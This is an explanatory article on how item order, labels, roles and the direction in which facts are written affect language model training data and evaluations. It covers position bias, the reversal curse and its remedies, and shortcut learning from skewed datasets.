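# Order and Direction Effects in Datasets and Evaluations for Language Models

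## What order and direction mean in a paired prompt

A language model is a computer program that reads a text, called the prompt, and writes a continuation of it. A paired prompt asks the model to choose between or compare two items, such as two answers to a question or two courses of action. The prompt's author must put one item before the other, and often must word the question so that it runs from one item to the other. The model's answer may depend on which item comes first, which is an order effect, or on whether the question runs from X to Y or from Y to X, which is a direction effect. Both effects matter to anyone who builds a dataset to train a model, or a test of what a model knows or prefers.

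Suppose a firm buys its parts from supplier X, and a manager asks a model whether the firm should switch to supplier Y. Four features of the prompt can vary separately. The content is the information about the suppliers' prices, delivery times, and defect rates. The display order is which supplier is listed first. The label is the name each option carries, here "A" or "B". The role is whether the wording treats a supplier as the starting point or the target of the switch. Here, X is the starting point and Y is the target. Direction is the assignment of the two suppliers to those roles. The table keeps the content fixed and changes one other feature at a time.

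| Version | Prompt | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The firm buys from X. Should it now choose (A) X or (B) Y? | |
| Swap | The firm buys from X. Should it now choose (B) Y or (A) X? | Display order |
| New labels | The firm buys from X. Should it now choose (B) X or (A) Y? | Label |
| Role reversal | The firm buys from Y. Should it now choose (A) X or (B) Y? | Role |

The swap looks odd because "B" comes before "A". Test designers often avoid this by relettering the options from the top, but then the item that moves up also becomes "A", so its position and label change together. If the model now favours that item, the cause could be position bias (a tendency to choose an item because of where it stands) or label bias (a tendency to choose it because of its label). *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026), a test for models that take images as well as text, uses two sets of conditions to separate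 the two. In one set, the order changes and the letters follow the new positions. In the other, the order stays the same while numbers replace the letters or the letters run in reverse, so a changed answer cannot come from position.

### Balanced for order, fixed in direction

In the swapped prompt, the firm still buys from X. A swap changes the display order but not the roles, which is easy to miss when checking a dataset. If a dataset shows each of 1,000 supplier questions in both display orders, the current supplier comes first in half the prompts, so order is perfectly balanced. But if the new supplier is better in every question, the dataset has only one direction, from worse to better.

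Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, its parameters, until its output comes close to a large body of examples. Fine-tuning is further, usually shorter training on a narrower set, which developers choose to teach a particular task or manner. A model fine-tuned on the 1,000 supplier questions could score full marks by always choosing the supplier the firm does not already have, without using the prices. This rule relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about.

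Counterbalancing, the usual remedy, means arranging a dataset so that each item, or each kind of item, appears equally often in each position, under each label or in each role. For questions with four options, *MM-SystemOneBias* uses four of the 24 possible orders (the original 1-2-3-4, then 2-4-1-3, 4-3-2-1 and 3-1-4-2), so that every option appears in every position exactly once. Reordering alone cannot counterbalance the roles in the supplier set, which also needs questions in which the firm already has the better supplier.

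Some paired prompts have no starting point or target. For example, developers often use a model in place of a human rater, giving it a question and two answers and asking it to pick the better one. *The Order Effect* (2025) describes a test of this kind on 1,958 examples from WebGPT, an OpenAI dataset of questions, each with two model-written answers and a score for which is better. The test switches the order of the answers and checks whether the model still picks the same one. Neither answer is a starting point or target, so display order and label are the main things to vary.

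### The symmetry a sound answer should have

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Write P(X over Y) for the probability that the model chooses X. A swap adds no information about the suppliers, so a sound answer should satisfy

$$P(X \text{ over } Y \mid X \text{ first}) = P(X \text{ over } Y \mid Y \text{ first}).$$

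The equation concerns which supplier the model chooses, not which letter it gives. If the first supplier listed is always labeled "A" and the second "B", a model that answers "A" before the swap should answer "B" after it. A model that answers "A" both times has chosen a different supplier after the swap.

Suppose a model chooses supplier X with probability 0.8 when X is listed first and 0.5 when Y is. The average, 0.65, is a fair estimate of the model's preference for X if its bias toward the first option is equally strong in both orders. But a model that always takes the first option has probabilities of 1 and 0, which average to 0.5, the same as for a model that is indifferent between the suppliers, so the two separate probabilities are needed to distinguish them. Equal probabilities in both orders don't make an answer correct, since a model that always recommends the more expensive supplier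 has them too.

Models do break the symmetry in practice. *Describe, Don't Decide* (2026) reports that exchanging two options, so the list read "A: no, B: yes", changed 11.8% of the direct answers from models that take images. Rewording the question had a larger effect. On 670 questions about colour and material, the models answered both whether two things were the same and whether they were different, and the two answers contradicted each other 31.4% of the time. This second test also checks consistency, but across wordings rather than layouts. It is not a swap, because the correct word changes from "yes" to "no" while the fact in the picture stays the same.

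For plain facts, it is reasonable to expect a model's answers to stay consistent when the question is reversed. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), which studies how models compare entities such as cities, points out that a model with perfect knowledge of the world would rank two cities the same way whether asked which was larger or which was smaller. Its main experiments present each pair in six wordings and two orders, for twelve prompts in all. Accuracy across these prompts does not distinguish a model that always names the first city, which scores exactly 50%, from one that guesses at random, which scores about the same.

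### When direction should matter

Role reversal, unlike a swap, can change the facts. Let d be the amount by which supplier Y beats supplier X over the life of a contract, and c the cost of changing suppliers in either direction. A firm that has X should switch to Y if d is greater than c. A firm that has Y should switch to X only if −d is greater than c. If the gap between the suppliers is smaller than c, both firms should keep their current supplier.

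If Y is 30,000 dollars cheaper than X and retooling costs 50,000 dollars, the first firm should keep X and the second should keep Y. A model that gives this advice recommends different suppliers for the same two offers, but a dataset that scored it as inconsistent would penalise correct answers. If the saving is 80,000 dollars instead, both firms should choose Y. A model that still favours each firm's current supplier shows status quo bias, which researchers have tested for directly in models.

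Some changes also cannot be undone. If Supplier X would scrap the firm's moulds as soon as the firm left, while Supplier Y would take the firm back at any time, the firm has more reason to be cautious about switching from X to Y than from Y to X. Direction also matters in causal questions, since "late deliveries lost us customers" can be true when "losing customers made the deliveries late" is false.

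Before calling an asymmetry an error, the person who builds the test has to check whether the reversal altered a fact. Changing "The firm buys from X" to "The firm buys from Y" does, because the firm now has a different supplier. But "Is Y more reliable than X?" and "Is X more reliable than Y?" differ only in the suppliers' grammatical roles. These two questions need opposite answers, unless the suppliers are equally reliable, but the answers should reflect the same ranking.

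### How people answer directed comparisons

People sometimes rank two items differently when a question reverses the direction of comparison. In *Asking comparative questions*, Wänke, Schwarz and Noelle-Neumann (1995) found that 45% of respondents blamed traffic more than industry for air pollution when the question compared traffic with industry, but 24% did when it compared industry with traffic. Across the paper's four studies, which involved 118 college students and 617 adults, reversing the comparison sometimes reversed the ranking of the two items.

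The usual explanation goes back to the psychologist Amos Tversky. In a statement of the form "a is like b", a is the subject and b the referent, his word for the standard of comparison. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, treated each object as a set of features and proposed that

$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A).$$

Here f measures how prominent a set of features is. Shared features raise the similarity S, features that only a has lower it with weight α, and features that only b has lower it with weight β. Tversky argued that people attend more to the subject, so α is larger than β. In an invented example, f is 5 for the features North Korea and China share, 2 for those only North Korea has, and 8 for those only China has, with θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. The similarity of North Korea to China is then 5 − 1 − 2 = 2, while the similarity of China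 to North Korea is 5 − 4 − 0.5 = 0.5. Asking how similar the two countries are "to each other" should make α and β equal and remove the difference.

Tversky tested this on Israeli college students with 21 pairs of countries, one more prominent than the other in each pair. Of 69 students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to its reverse. Two other groups of 77 rated the similarity of every pair, with the order of each pair reversed between the groups. Ratings were significantly higher on average when the less prominent country was the subject of the comparison. He also cautioned that symmetry seems to hold in many contexts and is often a useful approximation.

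A working paper, *Comparative judgements* (1992), extends the account from similarity to evaluation. If people attend mainly to the subject, its unique features count for more, so being the subject helps an item with unique good points and hurts one with unique bad points. In one experiment, students compared two candidates for an executive job. Candidate A had five positive and two neutral attributes, and candidate B had three positive and four neutral ones. Students who compared A with B preferred A, while those who compared B with A rated the two as equally qualified. On this account, traffic gets more blame for pollution when it is the subject because its own contribution comes to mind.

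In both surveys and prompts, the subject of a sentence usually comes first, so direction and word order tend to change together. Wänke (1996), in *Comparative judgments as a function of the direction of comparison*, separated the two by asking questions that put the referent first and the subject last. The direction effect remained, and she found no systematic effect of word order. But interviewers read the questions aloud, so the result does not cover position on a page, and some of the rearranged sentences may have been harder to follow. The result also gives no reason to expect that language models will ignore order.

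Schnell, in *Die Vergleichsrichtung bestimmt nicht das Ergebnis von Vergleichsprozessen* ("The direction of comparison does not determine the outcome of comparisons"), reported in 1991 that two independent studies had failed to reproduce a direction effect that Schwarz and Scheuring published in 1989. He used their original questions and new ones, and could not distinguish his results from chance. His paper predates the traffic result, so it does not test it.

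Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, tried to extend Tversky's work but mostly could not replicate it. In their first experiment, the average ratings for pairs of animals were 4.88 in both directions on a nine-point scale. Pairs of countries, presented the same way, averaged 5.48 and 5.39, which was not a reliable difference. A second experiment with 30 new pairs also found no systematic asymmetry in the ratings. The predicted effect appeared only in a third experiment, in which the same people rated each pair in one direction and then immediately in the other, and it was small (4.22 against 3.97).

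The size of the effect also seems to depend on how carefully people compare. *Comparative judgements* reports a much smaller effect among students who believed the task measured their social skills. In *Reasons for the Referent*, Hodges found that listing reasons before rating two options reduced direction effects. A direction effect in people is therefore worth testing for in each set of questions, since the 21-point gap on traffic does not show its usual size.

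*Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models* (Uprety, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models, including GPT-4, on Tversky's 21 country pairs, using four levels of randomness and three wordings, for a total of 96 settings. To count as human-like, a setting had to show a significant asymmetry in the same direction as in people, and the asymmetry had to disappear when both orders appeared in one prompt. The paper reports nine such settings, though its table lists eight. At its threshold of 0.05, chance alone would produce about five significant results in 96 tests, so this is weak evidence of a human-like effect. The second requirement is also doubtful as a standard of human likeness, since Aguilar and Medin found the asymmetry in people's ratings only when the same person judged both directions.

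Their design also changes order and role together in five of the eight settings in the table. Those five used "X is similar to Y" or "is X similar to Y", so exchanging the countries changes both their positions and their roles. The other three used "how similar are X and Y", which gives neither country a role, so the exchange changes only the order. The supplier question can be reworded to change the order while keeping the roles fixed. Y is the subject of both "Is Y more reliable than X?" and "Compared with X, is Y more reliable?", but X comes first only in the second. A difference between the two answers cannot come from direction, but it could come from either the order or the change in phrasing.

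## Choosing the direction in which a fact is written

Direction also matters in training data, even for a plain statement of fact. A firm that fine-tunes a model on its purchasing records could write "Norcast is the supplier of our pump housings" or "The supplier of our pump housings is Norcast". Both sentences state the same fact, but a model that has learned only the first may correctly answer a question about what Norcast supplies and fail to name the supplier of the pump housings. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer a question that gives B and asks for A.

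### The original experiments

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong et al., 2023) tested this with invented celebrities, so that the facts could not have been in the models' earlier training data. GPT-4 wrote the names and matching descriptions for facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Thirty facts always had the name first, and thirty always had the description first. Another thirty appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible. Each fact had 30 paraphrases in each order used for it.

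The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on this set and tested it with newly worded questions. On description-first facts, the largest version named the right person 96.7% of the time when given the description, but described the person correctly only 0.1% of the time when given the name. On name-first facts, it scored 50.0% in the trained direction and 0.0% in the other. The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a description is harder to match exactly than a name.

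A model that has partly learned a fact could still score zero, so Berglund and colleagues also compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the set. They found no significant difference in 12 fine-tuning runs on models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. More data and a different model family (Llama) did not help either.

The evidence from real facts is weaker. GPT-4 could name a parent of a famous person 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When the question gave the parent instead, GPT-4 named the child for only 33% of the pairs, even with ten attempts at each. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each direction appeared in GPT-4's training data, and the test included only pairs that GPT-4 had already answered correctly in one direction. The Llama-1 models, which were not used to select the pairs, showed the same gap.

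Well-known facts usually appear in both directions in a large training set, which can mask the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that rare facts may appear in only one direction, even in trillions of words of text. The facts in a firm's purchasing records are likely to be rare.

### Why the training signal runs one way

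Most language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effective LLM Knowledge Learning via Model Generalization*, treat this as ordinary supervised learning, in which each token is the label and everything before it is the input. For a document of T tokens, the training error is

$$\ell = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}).$$

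Training on "Norcast is the supplier of our pump housings" raises the probability of "pump housings" given "Norcast is the supplier of our". The model is also trained to predict "Norcast", but nothing comes before it, so the model learns at most that the name can open a sentence. The training loss has no term for the probability of "Norcast" given "pump housings", so that probability contributes nothing to the gradient, which training uses to adjust each parameter to reduce the error.

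The reverse answer could still improve as a side effect, because an update that attaches "pump housings" to the model's internal representation of "Norcast" might also attach "Norcast" to its representation of "pump housings". Berglund and colleagues sketch a possible explanation for why this does not happen, though they do not prove it. The update may be "myopic", meaning that it depends only on predicting "pump housings" from "Norcast" now, not on having to predict "Norcast" from "pump housings" later.

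This account also explains why paraphrasing helps with some questions and not others. Zhu and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 invented biographies that gave details such as each person's employer, college and home town. As the model got better at predicting the employer in the biography, it also got better at answering "Which company did this person work for?", and three paraphrases of each biography worked much better than one version. The person's name comes before the employer's both in the biography and in the question and its answer. Berglund and colleagues' paraphrases also kept the original order, so none of them trained the model to answer the reverse question. The practical rule for dataset authors is to write each fact so that whatever the question will ask for comes last.

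This type of network can learn to reverse facts despite the curse. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave every entity its own single symbol instead of a name made of several tokens. They trained standard networks on thousands of entities with facts in both directions and a second group with facts in only one direction, then tested the second group's missing direction. The networks scored between 0.81 and 0.98 on mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. These are the best scores from any point in training, so they somewhat overstate performance.

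Wang and Sun attribute the failure on ordinary text to the way networks represent names. A network may build one representation of an entity when it reads the name and a different one when it has to produce the name, so the two directions of a fact never connect. Entities with similar names also interfere with each other. If a and b are the internal representations of two entities, and α and β the activations that produce them, one training step of size η changes a by

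$$\Delta a = -\eta \lVert \alpha \rVert^2 \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} - \eta\, \alpha^{\top}\beta\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}.$$

The first term is the correction meant for a. The second is part of the correction meant for b, and it grows with the overlap between α and β. It would probably be larger for two suppliers called "Norcast Metals" and "Norcast Marine" than for two with unrelated names.

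### The weights that stay at zero

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) traces the curse to an asymmetry in the weights of simplified models, in which learning to go from A to B does not strengthen the link from B to A. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result by a different proof and uses it to look for a remedy.

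They study a network with one layer that reads an entity s and a relation r, such as "Alice" and "husband", and scores every possible answer. With z for the vector that represents each token, the scores are

$$\tfrac{1}{2} W z_s + \tfrac{1}{2} W z_r.$$

The part of the weight matrix W that deals with entities has four blocks. With outputs in the rows and inputs in the columns, they are

$$\begin{pmatrix} \text{Alice from Alice} & \text{Alice from Bob} \\ \text{Bob from Alice} & \text{Bob from Bob} \end{pmatrix},$$

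where Alice stands for all the wives and Bob for all the husbands. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" puts positive weights in the lower-left block. The question "Who is Bob's wife?" needs weights in the upper-right one.

Many matrices fit the forward facts equally well. Gradient descent tends toward the one with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. Ma and colleagues prove that after forward-only training this solution has zeros in the upper-right block, so the network gives the correct wife the same score as every other wife.

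Their remedy, the identity bridge, adds sentences that contain no new information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". A simplified case with one couple and no relation tokens shows why this could work. Let x be the weight that the reverse question needs:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & x \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \text{ before the bridge}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \text{ after it}.$$

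The first matrix has a nuclear norm of 1 + |x|, which is smallest when x is 0. The second matrix's nuclear norm falls from about 2.24 when x is 0 to 2 when x is 1. Once the bridge sentences have filled the diagonal, a positive reverse weight makes the matrix simpler, so training favours it. The full proof makes strong assumptions, including that the network attends equally to both tokens and that "husband" and "wife" have exactly opposite vectors.

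The remedy was less reliable in a real model. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 invented couples. With the plain bridge sentences, it never learned the reverse answers, and about 60% of the time it completed "The wife of Bob is" with "Bob". It got about 50% of the reverse answers right only when they changed the bridge to "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeated each forward fact six times. Accuracy also depended on the names, ranging from close to 100% when they were one-token numbers to 10% when they were three tokens long, which fits Wang and Sun's explanation. Changing weight decay, which keeps the parameters small, moved accuracy between 12% and 55%.

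The reworded bridge also uses the word "wife", so the author must already know the inverse relation and could write "Bob's wife is Alice" directly. The identity bridge is therefore more useful for explaining the curse than for building a dataset.

### Models that fill in blanks

The training method affects how severe the reversal curse is. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model whose training includes filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task built from names and descriptions, while Llama scored 0%. The paper also introduces a fine-tuning method that raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

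Masked diffusion models learn to restore randomly hidden tokens in a text from the tokens on both sides. They generate text by starting with every token hidden and filling them in over several steps. These models have a milder reversal curse, and the usual explanation is that hiding A in "A is B" trains the model to recover A from B.

Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, argue that this explanation is incomplete. Training on "[blank] is B" puts the blank before B, but the reverse question, "B is [blank]", puts it after. Something has to carry the learning from one layout to the other. In their one-layer model, a token B at position j adds

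$$\alpha_{i,j}\, Y_{A,B}$$

to the score of answer A for a blank at position i. Y is the stored evidence that B points to A, and α is the attention that the blank pays to B. In most current models, position affects attention but not the content that a token passes on, so Y is the same in both layouts. Training on the first layout raises Y, and the second layout can use it provided the blank still attends to B. Jeon and colleagues prove, under some statistical assumptions, that attention scores in the two layouts tend to rise and fall together.

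They tested this on short strings in which a lowercase letter always came before its capital. When the order was reversed, a one-layer masked diffusion model recovered the lowercase letter 34% to 56% of the time, depending on string length. A next-token model scored 0%, although it was almost perfect in the trained order. They then changed only the diffusion model's position encoding. For strings of ten characters, reverse accuracy was 11.5% with an encoding that mixes position into the content, 43.1% with the standard relative encoding, and 99.8% with a relative encoding that should preserve attention best. The theory predicts this ranking, so the result is good evidence for their mechanism.

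The strings in Jeon and colleagues' first experiment contain no relation, so the model only has to handle a new position, not infer that the inverse of "child" is "parent". In a second experiment, they fine-tuned LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model, on sentences about parents and children. The probability of the right answer to the reverse question rose steadily but stayed below that of the forward question. They say their analysis does not explain how a model learns the inverse of a relation.

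### One fact or two

A model that answers correctly in both directions might have stored one fact that it can retrieve in either direction, or two separate facts. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) looked for this difference inside BERT, which learns by restoring hidden words, and Gemma-3 4B, a next-token model that they trained to read a sentence with some words hidden and then write it out in full.

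Both methods had some success in reverse. On the invented celebrities, BERT scored 86.4% and Gemma 45.0%, while ordinary next-token training stayed near zero even though the training set stated many other facts in both directions. Coda-Forno and colleagues then repeated the training without hiding the starting point of any fact, so neither model had to recover A from B. Reverse accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could run this test.

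They also compared the models' internal states for a fact and its reverse, and found them far apart. If a model derived one direction from the other, the step between the two states might look similar for every fact, so the researchers trained a linear classifier to recognise that step. In Gemma, the classifier could not distinguish the step to a fact's reverse from the step to an unrelated fact. In BERT, it mostly confused the reverse with other facts about the same entity.

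The evidence therefore favours two separate facts, one for each direction. It is not conclusive, because a linear classifier would miss a more complicated connection and the distances are averages over only 20 facts. It is also compatible with the shared evidence in Jeon and colleagues' model. There, every question that gives B and asks for A uses the same number, Y<sub>A,B</sub>, wherever the blank is, but a question that gives A and asks for B uses a different number, Y<sub>B,A</sub>.

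A dataset author may therefore need to write a correction in both directions. If the firm replaces Norcast, a new sentence that answers "Who supplies the pump housings?" may not change the model's old answer to "What does Norcast supply?" Berglund and colleagues cite earlier work in which edits to single facts in a model changed one direction and not the other.

### The same facts in the prompt

The curse largely disappears when the facts are in the prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of facts with placing the same facts in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. The model almost always answered reversed questions about invented celebrities correctly when the facts were in the prompt, and almost always incorrectly after fine-tuning. Each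 question offered four names, so guessing would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model scored lower because it favored names that had come last in its training sentences, whatever the question.

In-context learning had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning for comparisons between invented things. The training set contained sentences like "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the test question was whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the nonsense words may make it harder for the model to reason over a long prompt.

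They also found an exception to the reversal curse in a third dataset, where 2,200 short articles described 110 categories of animals and objects, with invented words in place of the real ones. Fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals here, though in-context learning was still clearly better. A model that has read "birds include eagles" may be able to infer that eagles are a type of bird from other facts it has read, such as that eagles have wings. Isolated facts, such as a list of part numbers and suppliers, don't allow this kind of inference.

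If facts are in the prompt, the model has to process them again for every question. Performance can also drop as the prompt grows. Partly for this reason, Lampinen and colleagues included only one document in eight in the prompt for their largest datasets.

### Choosing what to write

If users will always give the same part of a fact and ask for the other, writing it in one direction is enough, as long as the answer comes last. If they will ask for either part, the author can write the fact in both directions, reverse the text automatically, or add inferences that a model has made in context.

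Writing both directions is the most direct choice because it trains each answer explicitly, which a swap does not do. Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers*, used random strings to measure how hard each direction is to learn. A small GPT-2 network learned both directions equally well when each string had exactly one partner, but when five strings shared one partner, the reverse direction was harder, even after accounting for its five correct answers. The gap almost vanished in a network already trained on real text (0.06, compared with 1.16 without that training), so it may matter little for fine-tuning. Reverse questions can still have several correct answers, though. If Norcast supplies five parts, the answer to "What does Norcast supply?" needs to include all five.

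The reverse sentence also has to be true. "Norcast supplies our pump housings" can be reversed, but "every approved supplier has a safety certificate" does not mean that every supplier with a certificate is approved. The celebrity dataset avoids this problem because each description fits only one person, as *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) notes. For questions about switching from one option to another, the author has to work out the reverse answer separately, as with the retooling costs earlier.

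Reversing the text takes less judgement because nobody has to find an inverse relation. Golovneva and colleagues train on each passage twice, once as written and once with the word order reversed but names and other chosen phrases kept whole. "Norcast is the supplier of our pump housings" would become "pump housings our of supplier the is Norcast", which puts the supplier's name last. With the same data, their models did better than standard ones on ordinary tasks, and with the same amount of computation they did far better on reversals. However, half of the training text is not normal language, and Coda-Forno and colleagues warn that such methods can distort what a model learns about language. The software also has to recognise which words form a name.

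The third option uses in-context learning to improve fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues had a model rephrase and reverse each training sentence, and draw conclusions from a document with the rest of the dataset in the prompt. They then added the results to the training set. Fine-tuning on this larger set did about as well as in-context learning on the celebrity reversals and often better on the invented categories. The method takes extra computation before training, but the finished model doesn't need the facts in its prompt. The main risk is that the generated text contains errors. Zhu and colleagues caution that a model can change facts when it paraphrases, and it can also easily write a false inverse, so someone should check at least a sample.

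Reversing whole problems raises a further difficulty. A forward problem might ask for the energy of a gas molecule given its temperature, and its inverse would ask for the temperature given the energy. In *When Inverse Data Outperforms*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 forward problems with worked solutions, had a model write an inverse of each, and fine-tuned models of three sizes on different mixtures of the two. The table shows average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science.

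| Training set | 3B model | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 forward | 25.9% | 42.6% | 50.6% |
| 1,000 inverse | 27.5% | 46.6% | 57.4% |
| 500 of each | 24.5% | 40.3% | – |
| 1,000 of each | 23.1% | 31.5% | 53.6% |

Inverse problems alone gave the best results at every model size. Mixing the two directions hurt the smaller models, and the full mixture hurt them more than the half-size one. For the 14B model, the mixture still beat forward problems alone. Some of these differences come from very few questions. On one test, each question is worth 3.3 points, so the 14B model's rise from 20.0% to 33.3% amounts to four more correct answers.

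Deng and colleagues conclude that the two directions send conflicting training signals. After training on the mixture, the models gave a problem's own solution only a slightly higher probability than the solution to its inverse. Further training that rewarded the matching solution raised the 7B model from 31.5% to 38.6%, well below the 46.6% from training on inverse problems alone. Nobody had checked the inverse problems by hand, so errors in them may have contributed.

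These results concern long chains of reasoning, not recalling single facts, so they are not a reason to avoid writing a supplier's name in both directions. Later work still combines forward and inverse problems. *DGPO* (2026) groups three forward and three inverse solutions for each of 817 problems and adds an explicit training signal for direction. *Construting Reverse Thinking* (2026) keeps a share of forward problems so that the model does not forget how to solve them. Anyone planning such a mixture should first compare it with each direction alone, using the same number of examples.

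## How a fixed position or role becomes a shortcut

A dataset that states facts in only one direction leaves the other direction untrained. When the task is instead to choose between two items, a fixed direction can reveal the answer.

Suppose a publisher wants a model to pick the better of two versions of a text. Its editors collect 1,000 pairs of a draft and a revision, and judge the revision better in 900 of them. Each prompt labels the draft and the revision, and the two appear first equally often. A model that always chooses the revision would score 90% on these pairs, regardless of what the texts contain, but only 50% on a test in which drafts and revisions win equally often.

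A model may follow the role even after it has learned to judge the texts by their content. Suppose it can pick the better text 80% of the time from content alone, but the role identifies the better text more often than that in the training data. When the two disagree, the role is more likely to be right, so a model that weighs both correctly will always follow the role. It will then make the same choices as a model that cannot read, and score 50% on the balanced test instead of the 80% it would have scored using content alone.

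Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, give a formula for this. They assume that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data exactly, and that the shortcut and the content are unrelated once the right answer is fixed. The log-odds that a text is the better one (the logarithm of the probability that it is, divided by the probability that it is not) then split into two parts:

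$$\text{log-odds} = c + \log \frac{P(\text{role} \mid \text{better})}{P(\text{role} \mid \text{worse})}.$$

Here c is the evidence from the content alone. In the publisher's data, 90% of the better texts and 10% of the worse ones are revisions, so the second term adds log 9, or about 2.2, for every revision and subtracts the same amount for every draft. If the content favours the draft at odds of 4 to 1, the model still favours the revision at 9 to 4. Counterbalancing the roles removes this bias because the second term is zero when revisions are equally common among the better and the worse texts.

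### Why training finds the rule early

To follow the rule, the model only has to connect the word "revision" to the answer. That word appears in every prompt, while the signs of good writing differ from text to text.

The rule also lowers the training loss quickly. With natural logarithms, a model that gives each text an even chance has an average loss of 0.69. Learning only the rule lowers this to 0.33, learning only to read lowers it to 0.50, and learning both lowers it to 0.25. Once the model has learned the rule, learning to read reduces the loss by only 0.07 more, compared with 0.19 if the roles carried no information about the answer. The shortcut therefore removes much of the training pressure to learn the real task.

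### Answers in the first sentence

The early evidence concerned position, not role. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) used SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages in which each answer is a phrase from the passage. The answer is in the first sentence for 28,263 of the 87,599 training questions. They trained one copy of BERT on only those questions and another on the same number of questions chosen at random. They scored both by F1, which measures how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct one. On the ordinary test set, the copy trained on first-sentence answers scored 37.48%, and the other scored 85.06%. The copy trained on first-sentence answers scored 85.81% when the answer was in the first sentence and 12.12% when it was anywhere else.

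BERT could learn to read from the same questions once the answers no longer fell in one fixed part of the text, because training then did not reward it for ignoring the rest. When Ko and colleagues cut each training passage down to its first sentence, BERT's score on full test passages rose to 81.18%. Shuffling the sentences of the training passages raised it to 81.90%. Neither change fully solves the problem, since answers may still cluster at particular word positions, and a model cannot properly learn to combine information across sentences from shuffled passages.

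Ko and colleagues' best remedy was to give the model the shortcut during training and take it away afterwards. If p is the model's probability for an answer at position i, and b is a score based only on how often training answers fall in that sentence, training uses

$$\hat{p}_i = \text{softmax}(\log p_i + g \log b_i),$$

where softmax turns the scores into probabilities and g is a weight that the model learns for each question. Because b already accounts for position, the model can lower its loss further only by learning something else. At test time, it uses p alone. This brought BERT up to 81.64%, but only to 42.24% when g was fixed at 1. In the publisher's case, the equivalent would be to add the bonus of 2.2 to every revision during training and remove it for use. Someone has to know about the shortcut beforehand to do this.

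*Single-Sentence Reader* (Tran and Kretchmar, 2023) repeated the experiment with small and large versions of three models. After training on first-sentence answers, the six models averaged 91.1% F1 on test questions of the same kind and 22.9% on the rest. After training on an equally large mixed set, they averaged 90.3% and 89.8%. A test with the same skew as the training data would therefore have ranked the biased models slightly higher. The larger versions were no less biased. The small version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 34.3% on the remaining questions, and the large version scored 22.2%.

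All these models answer by selecting a position in the passage, which probably makes position unusually easy to use as a shortcut. Current models write out their answers, and *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) finds less position bias in larger ones on multiple-choice questions. But that result is for models as their developers released them, not for models fine-tuned on a skewed dataset.

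### How many counterexamples it takes

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, compared answer position with two other shortcuts. One was to look for the answer in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question. The other was to pick the only phrase of the right type, such as the only date when the question asks "when". They trained models on questions that all three shortcuts could solve, then tested them on questions that only one could solve. The models scored highest on the questions that only position could solve, and they reached most of that score within the first several hundred training steps. They also did better when one of the other shortcuts worked than when none did, so they had learned more than position.

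Shinoda and colleagues also measured how much information a model needs to learn the answers when only one shortcut works. On Google's NaturalQuestions dataset, BERT needed 6.28 kilobits for the position shortcut, 12.24 for word matching and 11.76 for type matching. On SQuAD, however, RoBERTa needed slightly less for word matching than for position.

They then built training sets of 5,000 SQuAD questions with different shares of counterexamples, questions on which a shortcut fails. For position, BERT scored equally well on questions where the shortcut works and questions where it fails when 70% of the training questions were counterexamples. A higher share made it worse at finding answers in the first sentence. For word and type matching, almost no share closed the gap. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that shortcuts that are easier to learn need fewer counterexamples, although they cite earlier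 work on grammar tasks that found the opposite. The gap for word matching may also remain because questions that repeat the passage's wording are easier even for a model that doesn't use the shortcut.

The 70% is not a target for other datasets. In the whole of SQuAD, 68% of the answers are outside the first sentence, and in Ko and colleagues' tests, BERT trained on all of it did equally well whether the answer was in the first sentence or a later one. Because a passage has several sentences, a fair spread puts most answers outside the first. A pair has only two roles, and the bonus in Matton and colleagues' formula disappears when the split between them is even.

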